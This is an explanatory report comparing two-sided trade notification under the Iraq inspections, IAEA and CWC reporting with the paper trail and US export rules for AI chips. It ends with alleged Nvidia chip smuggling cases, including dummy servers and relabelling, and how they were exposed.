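Inspectors noticed several cases of Iraqi facilities obtaining notifiable goods outside the system. Iraq said the facilities had bought them from private trading companies in Iraq, on what it called the "local market". The goods were foreign, so someone had imported them, but the facility using them could claim to have made an ordinary domestic purchase. UNMOVIC saw these purchases as a sign that Iraq was shifting its buying from government offices to private businessmen and their networks. The local traders hid the end user, much as the foreign brokers had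 in the 1980s.

The rules also covered a related trick, in which a seller ships goods to a third country without knowing that they will go on to Iraq. Customs officers usually treat such goods as in transit, so the third country might not record an import. The rules therefore required the transit country to notify the joint unit if it learned that Iraq had become the final destination. The same requirement applied to goods in a bonded warehouse, where importers store goods before paying duty. But this only helped if somebody told the transit country the true destination.

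Iraq's declarations were also unreliable. UNSCOM (1997) reported in April that its teams had inspected sites with several hundred pieces of undeclared dual-use equipment. The sites had often given accurate figures to the National Monitoring Directorate, which altered them before passing them on. The inspectors presumably knew this because they could compare a factory's own figures with those the Directorate submitted. UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1999) adds that monitoring teams had also found growth media that Iraq had not declared. The teams found this material because they were on site. Comparing the seller's and buyer's reports would not have revealed it if the seller had not reported it either.

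The inspectors left Iraq on 16 December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq stopped sending its notifications. For almost four years, supplier governments went on notifying the UN of exports, but the UN had no Iraqi notifications to compare them with and nobody in Iraq to visit the end users. Iraq kept filling in its forms without sending them, and handed over the backlog shortly before inspectors returned in November 2002, along with summary figures for the whole period.

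Inspectors could still check the late forms against what supplier governments had reported at the time. But when a form arrives three years late, inspectors cannot use it to meet a shipment at the port or tag a machine before somebody moves it.

The most serious gap was sales that neither side reported, such as those of the 380 or more missile engines that Iraq imported in these years. Its missile establishment obtained them through a local trading company, a foreign one and a state trading company that Iraq's military-industrial authority controlled. When the inspectors returned, they pieced together the wider purchasing network from interviews, Iraq's declarations, material found during inspections and data recovered from computers.

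Two-sided notification alone could not have exposed the missile engine purchases. It reveals a false or missing report only when the other side has filed a true one. If neither the buyer nor the seller reports the sale, or if the seller's government does not know about it, there is no discrepancy to investigate. The method is therefore best at catching a dishonest buyer who deals with an honest seller, as in the growth-media case.

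### How the IAEA analyses nuclear trade

The IAEA must track nuclear trade worldwide, and it asks less of buyers than the Iraqi system did. Its main source of information on equipment is the Additional Protocol, which a state can accept in addition to its ordinary inspection agreement. A state with a protocol in force must report every export of certain nuclear equipment and materials, such as reactor components, parts for enrichment plants and heavy water. Each report identifies the goods and gives their quantity, the date of export and the place where the buyer intends to use them. Reports are due within sixty days of the end of each quarter.

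The importing state must confirm an exporter's report only if the IAEA asks, and then has sixty days to answer. Inspectors therefore receive the seller's report of each sale automatically and request the buyer's confirmation when they have a question. This is much less work for everyone than two forms per sale, but an import from a state without an Additional Protocol may never appear in the reports.

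For shipments of uranium and other nuclear material, the sender reports the quantity it shipped, the receiver reports the quantity it measured on arrival, and the IAEA compares the two figures. Small differences are normal because laboratories weigh and analyse batches in slightly different ways.

The protocol's equipment list also omits goods that a weapons programme would buy. It covers items designed or prepared especially for nuclear use, but not most dual-use goods, such as the machine tools and vacuum pumps that many kinds of factories buy. The IAEA tries to fill this gap with voluntary information. Since 1993 states have been able to report nuclear exports and imports beyond those their agreements require them to report. After investigators uncovered the supply network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, the IAEA also began asking companies, with their governments' consent, to share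 suspicious enquiries. A company that refuses a suspicious order has no export to report, but it can still tell the IAEA who wanted the goods and what they asked for.

An analyst then compares this information with what the buying state has declared about its nuclear programme. Suppose an exporter reports selling several tonnes of heavy water to a state whose declared reactors all use ordinary water. The analyst would check whether the delivery address belongs to a declared site and whether any declared project needs that much heavy water. The analyst would also look for purchases of suitable fuel and pressure equipment, which a state building a heavy-water reactor would need. The order might still be innocent, because laboratories and some manufacturers use heavy water, though usually in much smaller amounts.

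If the explanation does not fit, the IAEA asks the state to clarify. Under the protocol, the agency may not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to answer. Inspectors can also request access to a place to resolve the inconsistency, normally after asking for an explanation, but earlier if delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. This process is slower than the Iraqi rule, under which an unreported item was presumed illegal, but it is fairer to an honest state. Few governments seem likely to accept the Iraqi rule voluntarily.

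### Why chemical exporters and importers disagree

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses two-sided reporting on a much larger scale. It divides the chemicals it controls into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with very few peaceful uses, including nerve agents. The sending and receiving governments must both notify the OPCW of a transfer of these chemicals, generally thirty days beforehand. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more ordinary industrial uses. For these, each state reports its total imports and exports of each chemical for the year, broken down by country, within ninety days of the end of the year.

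The quantity one state reports exporting to another should equal the quantity the other reports importing, but the totals often disagree. The OPCW has had to deal with such discrepancies for many years, and most of the familiar explanations for them are unrelated to weapons.

Timing can cause a discrepancy even when both states report correctly. Suppose a company exports 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and dyes but can also be used to make mustard gas. The ship leaves on 20 December and arrives in January. The exporting state counts the 40 tonnes in one year and the importing state counts them in the next, so the comparison shows a discrepancy of 40 tonnes in each year.

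Transit causes similar problems. If a Swiss customer's order passes through Rotterdam, the exporting state may record the Netherlands as the destination. The Dutch authorities may treat the goods as in transit and report nothing, while Switzerland reports an import from the country of origin. The records of one honest sale then show two apparent discrepancies, which look like a missing Dutch import and a concealed export to Switzerland.

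States also gather their figures differently. One may add up its export licences, which include sales that never went ahead, while another uses customs records of actual shipments. Customs codes may group a controlled chemical with harmless ones. For a mixture, one state may report the weight of the whole product and another only the weight of the controlled chemical in it. Some discrepancies arise because a state files late or does not collect the data properly.

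To try to reduce the problem, the member states adopted guidelines in 2008 that define import and export, for these declarations, as the physical movement of the chemical from one state to another, excluding transit. This should help with cases like the shipment through Rotterdam, if each national authority can get its companies and customs officers to count the same way. The definitions don't resolve mismatches from shipments that leave in one year and arrive the following January.

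When the figures disagree, the OPCW's staff ask the states concerned to look for the cause. This is difficult because yearly totals contain no transaction numbers, so officials on each side have to search their companies' files for the sales that make up the difference. OPCW inspectors visit chemical plants, but their routine inspections do not cover firms that only trade in the chemicals or store them. A discrepancy is therefore weak evidence of diversion, and so many discrepancies have ordinary causes that a real diversion could easily go unnoticed.

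### What makes matching work

Both sides must count the same things. Before the Iraqi system started, UNSCOM found that its original lists described some goods only in general terms, so UNSCOM (1995) presented revised lists that were precise enough for customs officers to know what to report. Three years later, UNSCOM found that some supplier governments still did not understand which items they had to report. The chemical figures show that both sides also have to agree on when a sale counts, which country counts as the destination, and whether to report a licence or a delivery. A transaction number avoids much of this work, and presumably would for AI chips too.

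Both sides must also report, and neither must be able to adjust its report to match the other's. The Council kept the notifications confidential, mainly to protect commercial secrets, but this also made it harder for Iraq to learn exactly what a seller's government had disclosed. If the buyer and seller are working together, two reports offer little more assurance than one, and an independent record from a shipper, a bank or a transit country is more useful.

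Finally, inspectors have to visit, because matching reports show only that a buyer received the goods at some point, and the buyer may have moved them the next day. In 1995 UNSCOM wrote that no single part of its monitoring system would be enough, and UNMOVIC concluded from the years without inspectors that their absence had made the notifications less effective. Those who drafted the rules for Iraq noted that no other export or import control came with such extensive inspection rights. The Council imposed those rights on Iraq as part of the ceasefire after the Gulf War, so they are a difficult model for an agreement that states would join voluntarily.

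## What records does the sale of an AI chip leave?

No inspectorate matches sellers' and buyers' reports of AI chip sales, so anyone tracing a chip has to start from the records that companies and customs offices keep for their own purposes. A data-centre chip changes hands many times between the factory and the rack, and someone records each transfer. But most of the companies involved know only whom they bought from and whom they sold to.

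### From wafer to server

Nvidia designs its chips and orders them from a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry, usually TSMC, prints many copies of the design on each silicon wafer. It records the wafer's production lot, the number of working chips and the factory that receives them next.

The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all of it. TSMC or a specialised packaging company then joins the processor and the memory into one unit and tests it.

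An inspector could count chips by checking these companies' records against one another. Suppose a certain processor takes six stacks of memory, and the memory makers' invoices show that they delivered 600,000 stacks for it. The packagers can't have finished more than 100,000 processors. If the designer reports selling 80,000, someone should be able to show the inspector the other 20,000, the unused memory, or the scrap.

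The same records contain almost no information about end users. The foundry knows who designed the chip, and the memory maker knows who ordered the memory. Even the designer's name can mislead, because a company barred from buying advanced chips could have a friendly design firm order them from the foundry.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to deal with this in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which set out checks for foundries and for the outside companies that package and test chips. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless the manufacturer overcomes the presumption, for example by showing that BIS has approved the designer. BIS tightened the rules in November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a designer with headquarters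 in Israel, for instance, now needs BIS's individual approval.

Foundries that make restricted AI chips for "authorized" designers must also report to BIS every quarter what they exported or transferred, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Makes Computer Chip Exports Even More Bureaucratic Nightmare*. The first report covered the three months to 30 April 2025. BIS receives these figures before any reseller is involved. But the reports do not count all AI chips, because "authorized" designers are a separate category from "approved" ones.

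The finished chips go to a server maker, which typically builds eight of them into each server. Each chip and each server has its own serial number, and the server maker's build list shows which chips went into which server. An inspector who opens a server in a data centre can use this list to tell whether somebody has replaced the chips.

### From server to rack

A large cloud company may buy servers directly from the maker. Such a sale leaves few records, and they probably name the real user. Smaller buyers often go through a distributor, which sells to resellers, which sell to data centres or other resellers. Each seller invoices its buyer.

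Suppose a server maker in Taiwan sells 100 servers, containing 800 chips, to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor sells 60 of them to a reseller in Malaysia and 40 to a reseller in Thailand. If the distributor's invoices list serial numbers, an inspector who finds one of the servers in Shanghai can tell which reseller handled it. If the invoices give only quantities, each reseller can say it came from the other's batch.

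A freight forwarder, the company that arranges the transport, keeps a packing list and a copy of the bill of lading. These name the consignee, who may be another forwarder. A company shipping goods out of the United States also normally files an electronic report with the US government that names the ultimate consignee. But nobody files this report for a server that goes from a factory in Taiwan to a warehouse in Malaysia, because it is not exported from the United States, even when US licensing rules apply to the chips inside.

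The importing country's customs entry includes the importer's name and a tariff code, which groups AI servers with other computers. Published trade figures are even less specific. The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026) reports that Indonesia imported US$3.3 billion of semiconductors in the first seven months of 2026, 21.8% more than a year earlier. This figure doesn't show how many AI chips arrived or who they were for.

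Banks record who paid for the chips, which can reveal more than who took delivery. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) describes three recent US prosecutions in which money came from China, although the alleged smugglers presented the chips as going to customers elsewhere.

When a customer requests a warranty repair or technical support, the chip designer or server maker usually asks for the serial number and an address. These requests leave one of the few routine records that can show where a chip is a year after the sale. A buyer who is hiding the end use can avoid leaving this record by paying a local workshop to do the repair.

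| Who holds the records | What they keep | Whom the records name |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Orders to factories, sales ledger, serial numbers, warranty and support logs | Direct customers, and anyone who asks for support |
| Foundry | Designer's order, wafer lots, number of working chips, shipments | The designer |
| Memory maker | Orders, invoices, deliveries | The designer or packager |
| Packaging and testing company | Count of finished units, test results | The designer |
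| Server maker | Build list matching chips to servers, invoices, warranty logs | The first buyer, often a distributor |
| Distributor or reseller | Purchase orders, invoices, customer's statement of use | The next buyer, and the end user that buyer claims to serve |
| Freight forwarder | Packing list, bill of lading, proof of delivery | The consignee |
| Customs offices | Export filings and import entries | The exporter, importer or consignee |
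| Banks | Transfers, letters of credit | Whoever paid |
| Data centre | Delivery notes, installation plans, power contracts, customer accounts, access logs | Its own customers |

### Where the trail thins

Of the companies in this table, the data centre is the most likely to know the end user, but it is also the one a hidden buyer is most likely to own or pay. The foundry has little reason to lie about how many chips it made but doesn't know where they are. Nobody has a full list of the distributors and resellers in between, and each can account for only a few of the chips.

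Downstream records are also easier to falsify. In one of the cases Morrison Foerster describes, workers in US warehouses allegedly labeled the chips with an invented brand and described them in the paperwork as "adapters". An honest forwarder or customs officer would then copy the false description into the next set of records. Several matching documents are much weaker evidence if they were all copied from one dishonest shipper's description.

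Serial-number labels help only if they stay on the goods. News' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) describes a US indictment in which people allegedly used hairdryers to move the labels from real servers to dummy machines, while the real servers went on to China. An inspector who compared the dummies' labels with the server maker's invoice would have found that they matched. To catch the swap, the inspector has to switch the machine on, read the identity stored in the chips, and compare it with the build list.

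*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends that exporters try to catch false buyers before shipping by searching company filings for links between the customer and restricted firms, and by checking that the stated use fits the customer's actual business. These checks can expose a front company whose owners appear in a public register. Avellar says the ownership search works only as a screen before the sale, and the same is true of the check on stated use. The exporter can't learn from either what a legitimate buyer does with the servers six months later.

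### How long sellers must keep the papers

US export rules require companies to keep the records of a transaction for five years. The five years start from the export, or from the latest re-export or diversion the company knows about. The rules apply to foreign companies that re-export controlled chips as well as to American exporters.

Five years is long enough for a criminal investigation that starts soon after the sale, but rather short for the kind of reconstruction that UNSCOM attempted. In 1995, UNSCOM was asking about growth media that Iraq had imported in 1988, and a supplier with a five-year rule could have shredded its file in 1993. The United States first placed broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, so companies can lawfully start discarding records of the earliest sales under those controls in October 2027. A future inspectorate trying to establish how many chips a country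 already held would do well to ask for the old records before then.

A company cannot legally destroy a record once a government agency has asked for it. Morrison Foerster notes that investigators commonly begin with a notice ordering the company to preserve its documents, then follow with subpoenas, interviews and sometimes forensic copies of whole computers. But investigators have to identify the company first, and in a chain of resellers that may take years.

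### What BIS tells sellers to look for

In May 2025 BIS published guidance on how buyers divert AI chips and on the "red flags" that should make a seller stop and ask questions. The guidance focused particularly on data centres and companies that rent out computing power. It is mainly useful to investigators because it limits what a seller can later claim not to have known. Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, so a seller that ignores obvious signs cannot defend itself by saying it had no proof.

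Morrison Foerster found that many of the alleged smuggling schemes showed these warning signs. The owners of one company set it up 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips it sold. It allegedly sold to firms with no apparent history of using such chips and no equipment to run them. It listed freight forwarders as the final recipients and took payment from companies that were not supposed to receive anything. A seller, bank or forwarder could have noticed each of these signs from its own files.

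One warning sign in the guidance is a data centre that lacks the electricity, cooling or floor space for the servers it has ordered. This resembles the plausible-need test that UNSCOM applied to the growth media. An eight-chip server of Nvidia's H100 generation can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 500 can need around 5 megawatts before cooling. A company that orders 500 for a building with a 1-megawatt power contract has given a false or incomplete account of where the servers are going.

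Available power sets a firmer limit on an order than the customer's stated need for computing. But a buyer may have an honest reason to order more servers than its data centre can power, such as waiting for a new substation or planning to install them in stages at several sites. Comparing the order with the site's power also fails if the buyer names a data centre that is large enough and then sends the servers elsewhere.

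### The licence rule of November 2026

For more than two years, companies in Singapore and many other countries could buy advanced AI chips for their data centres without a US licence, as Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* explains. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licence requirement, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. Sales in this period therefore usually left no licence application, the government form on which the buyer would have had to name the end user.

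The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended this for five countries by requiring a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security staff. BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As an interim final rule, it is already binding, although BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

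BIS decides on applications case by case. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the factors BIS considers: US national security and foreign policy, how effective the destination's own export controls are, and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. The last two give destination governments a reason to help American investigators, since their companies' access to chips partly depends on that help. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

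The requirement does not apply to chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, as long as BIS receives certain reports. The exporter files these every month, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). According to National Law Review's summary, they list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any additional end users, the product name and stock code, its performance rating, the quantity and the date.

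The list doesn't include serial numbers. If a customs officer in a third country seizes a server, BIS will be able to see how many servers of that model each American company sent to Malaysia, for example, but it will need the exporter's or server maker's records to learn which company received the seized server. A column for serial numbers would have been little extra work for exporters, because server makers already record them.

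A front company in the United States could also exploit the exemption by setting up a branch in one of the five countries. Two of the three prosecutions that Morrison Foerster describes involved alleged smuggling companies in the United States, one in Florida and one in California. Such a company would have to be named in a monthly report along with its parent. That would give BIS more information than it had before, but someone there would still have to investigate the company.

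BIS cares about the parent company because its existing controls depend on a buyer's ownership as well as its location. In guidance of 31 May 2026, it confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). ("D:5" is the group of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.) BIS goes further in the introduction to the November rule. Holland & Knight quote it as saying that the controls have always covered purchases on behalf of such a company, even indirect ones, and that companies which read them more narrowly should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about past dealings "contestable". If BIS is right, a seller has to know who is funding the purchase and on whose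 behalf the invoiced customer is ordering.

The rule also creates new records about data centres, because an exporter must ask a foreign data centre how it checks its own customers and keep the answers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that if the data centre cannot or will not give enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before the sale. This rule is milder than the Iraqi rule on undeclared imports, but both count missing paperwork against the party that should have had it.

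In late November, TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Nvidia was holding back servers from four of the five countries while it and its partners worked out how to comply. The rule can do little about chips that had already arrived, except that it applies to new transfers of them within the five countries, so a data centre that sells its old servers to a neighbour may need a licence. But BIS has no complete list of those servers, so it may not notice when one is moved.

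BIS may have better records for some of the chips that go to China. A January 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register, lets it license certain older AI chips for Chinese buyers. It caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount that US customers receive, so the seller has to keep a running total for both. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before export, so one more organisation has a record of them.

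Head Topics reports that BIS approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. As with the British licences for growth media, this is the number approved, and deliveries may have been much lower.

### Can BIS use what it receives?

The November rule gives BIS many more documents to read: licence applications for five countries, monthly reports from exporters, and applications from data centres that already serve Chinese customers, which must have a licence by 17 February 2027. BIS must also keep checking exports of all other dual-use goods.

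Congress raised BIS's budget by 23% for fiscal year 2026 and set aside several million dollars for semiconductor enforcement. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for 2027. Avellar thinks even this would not close the gap, and as of July 2026 blames the small budget and outdated technology for much of BIS's trouble in carrying out its existing checks.

On-site inspections are effective but take a lot of staff time, so Avellar would reserve them for high-risk exports and have exporters and accredited private auditors do more of the routine checking. This seems sensible because BIS can visit so few exports. AI servers are easier to prioritise than most goods because each is worth so much and relatively few companies make them. However, an exporter has a commercial interest in concluding that its customers are legitimate, and an auditor it pays may share that interest.

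BIS could learn more from its visits by using the records to choose them. Visiting a buyer that appears in a monthly report for the first time, orders hundreds of servers and has no visible power supply is a better use of an officer's day than visiting a random warehouse. To choose visits this way, somebody has to put the reports, applications and shipping data into one searchable system, which outdated technology makes harder.

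### What other governments can see

BIS cannot compel companies in Asia to answer a subpoena, so it depends on governments there. Taiwan's is probably the most important, because TSMC and several of the largest server makers keep their records there. Taiwan requires permits for exports of strategic high-tech goods, and in June 2025 it added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted customers. Its officials could in principle compare TSMC's output with the server makers' sales, and no other government is as well placed to do so.

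Singapore also licenses exports of strategic goods. It has said that it is not obliged to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but its police can investigate a buyer who lies to a supplier about the end user. They can act on a false statement made in Singapore even if Singapore's own law did not forbid the export.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export, tranship or send in transit advanced AI chips of US origin. But officials can't tell whether chips have left without a permit unless they know which chips came in. On 1 December 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and he asked Washington for a list of buyers, according to the Hindustan Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*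 (2026) adds that the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules without proper records of chip customers.

In a country with a customs service, every importer files an entry. The tariff codes presumably make these entries harder to use, because officials would have to pick the AI servers out of all the other computers that companies import. The importer may also be a forwarder or a reseller rather than the data centre.

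The US government may not have a complete list to send. Before November it did not require licences for most of these sales, and many of the servers came from factories outside the United States. BIS would therefore have to ask Nvidia and the server makers. Those companies could name their direct customers and provide the delivery addresses they had, and Malaysian officials could then take those names to the resellers.

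Malaysia also wants information from the buyers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. If Malaysia obtained both the sellers' list and the data centres' figures, it would have the beginnings of two-sided notification. If a data centre reported 200 servers and its supplier reported 300, Malaysia could ask the data centre to explain the difference.

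Such cooperation can be uncertain, as a case in Indonesia shows. The FBI asked Indonesian police to help trace chips that a local company had bought. The Business Times relays a Straits Times report that officers searched the office and found server racks but no AI chips. The police confirmed receiving the request but said they had not yet searched anything in connection with the case.

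## How were buyers of smuggled AI chips hidden and found?

Since November 2025, US prosecutors have brought or announced five cases against people who allegedly bought Nvidia's AI chips by giving a false buyer or destination, then sent or tried to send them to China. In an earlier case, the Justice Department charged two people who allegedly exported chips through ALX Solutions, a Californian company. The court papers describe the false documents, the route the goods took and sometimes the mistake that exposed the scheme.

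Most of these accounts remain unproven. A criminal complaint is an agent's sworn statement that there is probable cause, and an indictment is a grand jury's accusation. Only a guilty plea or a verdict settles whether a defendant committed the crime. At least two people and one company have pleaded guilty. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants across five cases and mentions judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but does not say in which cases. The status of some charges may therefore have changed since prosecutors announced them.

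### A property company that bought chips

Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used their company, Janford Realtor of Tampa, Florida, as a front to buy Nvidia chips and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Despite its name, the company never took part in a property deal, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors also charged Jing Chen, a student in Tampa, and Brian Raymond, whose Alabama electronics company allegedly supplied chips.

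Two shipments carrying 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips allegedly got through between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents stopped two more shipments, which contained ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100 chips and 50 separate H200 chips. The release gives no total value for the goods, but according to it, more than $3.89 million arrived from China. SFist's *East Bay Man at Center of Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia Supercomputers* (2025) relays a local report that two unnamed Chinese companies registered in Hong Kong sent the money. The public accounts do not identify the real buyer any more precisely.

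The allegedly false records were contracts and statements about where the chips were going. An honest supplier would presumably have asked why an estate agency needed 400 data-centre chips. But prosecutors say Raymond, who was best placed to ask, knew the chips were going abroad illegally.

Prosecutors haven't said publicly what first led agents to Janford. All four defendants are charged with conspiring to launder money, so bank records are probably important to the case. They had all been arrested by 20 November 2025, and the allegations against them remain unproven.

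### The warehouse in New Jersey

Investigators have said much more about Operation Gatekeeper, their name for the operation that broke up a network of buyers and shippers. Part of the case is also settled, since Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million of the funding came from China.

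Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. Fox (2025), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agent, set out the evidence against Yuan in a sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint*. According to Fox, the customer for some of the chips was a Hong Kong logistics company affiliated with an AI equipment supplier in Shenzhen. But the stated buyers were customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand, where the chips needed no licence.

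On 10 May 2025, agents received information that pallets of Nvidia chips bound for China were in a New Jersey warehouse. Fox does not identify the source of this information. Two days later, agents, one of them undercover, visited the warehouse and watched people replace Nvidia's labels with those of the invented brand. BIS then detained the chips and moved them to a government-controlled warehouse.

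The chips' paperwork had hidden the customer fairly well, but the people behind the shipment had to expose themselves to try to get it back. Strangers phoned the government's warehouse to ask about missing chips. The intended recipient believed the undercover agent had stolen the chips, and a contact in China offered the agent $1 million to release them if someone could inspect them first. Yuan allegedly helped find the inspectors, and at least four of the six worked for his company. Another employee of the company had also agreed to give agents information.

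Suppliers' records helped agents reconstruct earlier sales. Fox describes a Houston company, whose owner and dates match those of Hsu's company, that bought at least $60 million of chips from one large US technology company. Shipping records showed that chips from these purchases reached China, some through Singapore and Malaysia. Agents could trace one pickup from the seller's distribution centre on 14 March 2025 to a warehouse in New York the next day.

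The logistics company that ran the warehouse had much less informative records. Its orders typically gave only the number of pallets and their weight and dimensions, so searching them for Nvidia chips would probably have found nothing. But its representative told agents in an interview that a logistics company in China had asked it to receive the goods, which the paperwork didn't show.

Yuan also allegedly worried about records that looked wrong. When a contact told his employee to put false labels on a different batch of chips, Yuan said not to, because the labels might cause problems. The employee removed Nvidia's labels and left the boxes unlabeled.

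### Supermicro's largest customers

The biggest prosecution concerns Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed the company's office in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The indictment does not name the company, but Supermicro identified itself in a statement. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Supermicro said the men's alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with investigators. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro or Nvidia.

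The stated end user was a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang, working with brokers who had customers in China, told Company-1's executives what to order. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its site in Taiwan, and Company-1 then received them in Southeast Asia. A logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

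Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors valued the diverted servers only for a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China. The total may be far higher, since the alleged scheme lasted much longer, but the prosecutors' figure does not establish that the whole $2.5 billion was smuggled, as some news reports assume.

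Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Company-1 was Thai and that the servers went on to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Alibaba denies receiving them, and the Justice Department's release does not name a Chinese customer.

Company-1 and the defendants allegedly prepared false documents and messages to persuade Supermicro's compliance staff that Company-1 would use the servers itself. The rest of the sales file could have been accurate, because Company-1 did place the orders and Supermicro did deliver the servers to it. If each had reported the sale to an inspectorate, the two reports would have matched.

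UNSCOM could rely on the growth-media sellers' figures because those companies had no apparent reason to protect Iraq. By contrast, two senior people at Supermicro allegedly arranged the orders, so an inspector who asked Supermicro about Company-1 might have been referred to one of them. To detect the diversion from documents, the inspector would have needed records from someone uninvolved, such as the customs office of the country where Company-1 received the servers.

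Company-1's purchases were large enough that they should have attracted attention. ServerNews' Russian-language article *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* reports, based on the indictment, that Company-1 became one of Supermicro's largest customers in 2024 and brought Supermicro $99.7 million in a single quarter. A data-centre operator that buys on this scale needs buildings, electricity and customers, all of which an auditor can look for.

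### The dummy servers

In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance team audited the places where Company-1 was supposedly storing its servers. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already left for China and that the defendants had set out thousands of non-working replicas. EconoTimes reports that the auditors recorded 2,107 servers. It adds, citing the indictment, that one auditor was away at the time and lodging with a buyer.

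A Commerce Department officer inspected a warehouse in December. The day before, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker unpacking dummy servers. They used a hairdryer to move the labels, then repacked the dummies in Supermicro's packaging. Sun allegedly attended the inspection posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the officer's questions.

The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November and says it requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large in Taiwan.

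EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. According to ServerNews, Supermicro says it helped the Taiwanese authorities seize 50 servers that buyers had obtained by deception from an authorised reseller.

### What a serial-number check can establish

If the stickers were genuine, an auditor who read all 2,107 would have been just as wrong as one who read ten, because checking a label confirms only where the label is.

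Buyers had reportedly evaded these checks before. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up* relays an earlier report that some customers copied the serial numbers of Supermicro servers and put them on other machines. In other cases, smugglers changed the serial number in the server's operating system. An inspector who switches a machine on therefore also needs to read an identifier that the owner cannot change, and compare that with the server maker's build list.

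A cruder test would still have exposed replicas that did not work. Suppose the auditors had picked 20 machines at random and asked to see each one run a program. If half the machines in the warehouse were dummies, the chance of picking 20 real ones would be less than one in a million. If only one in ten were dummies, the auditors would miss them about 12% of the time, so catching a smaller diversion would require a larger sample. The auditors would have to choose the machines themselves and preferably arrive with little notice, whereas the December inspection gave Company-1 time to prepare.

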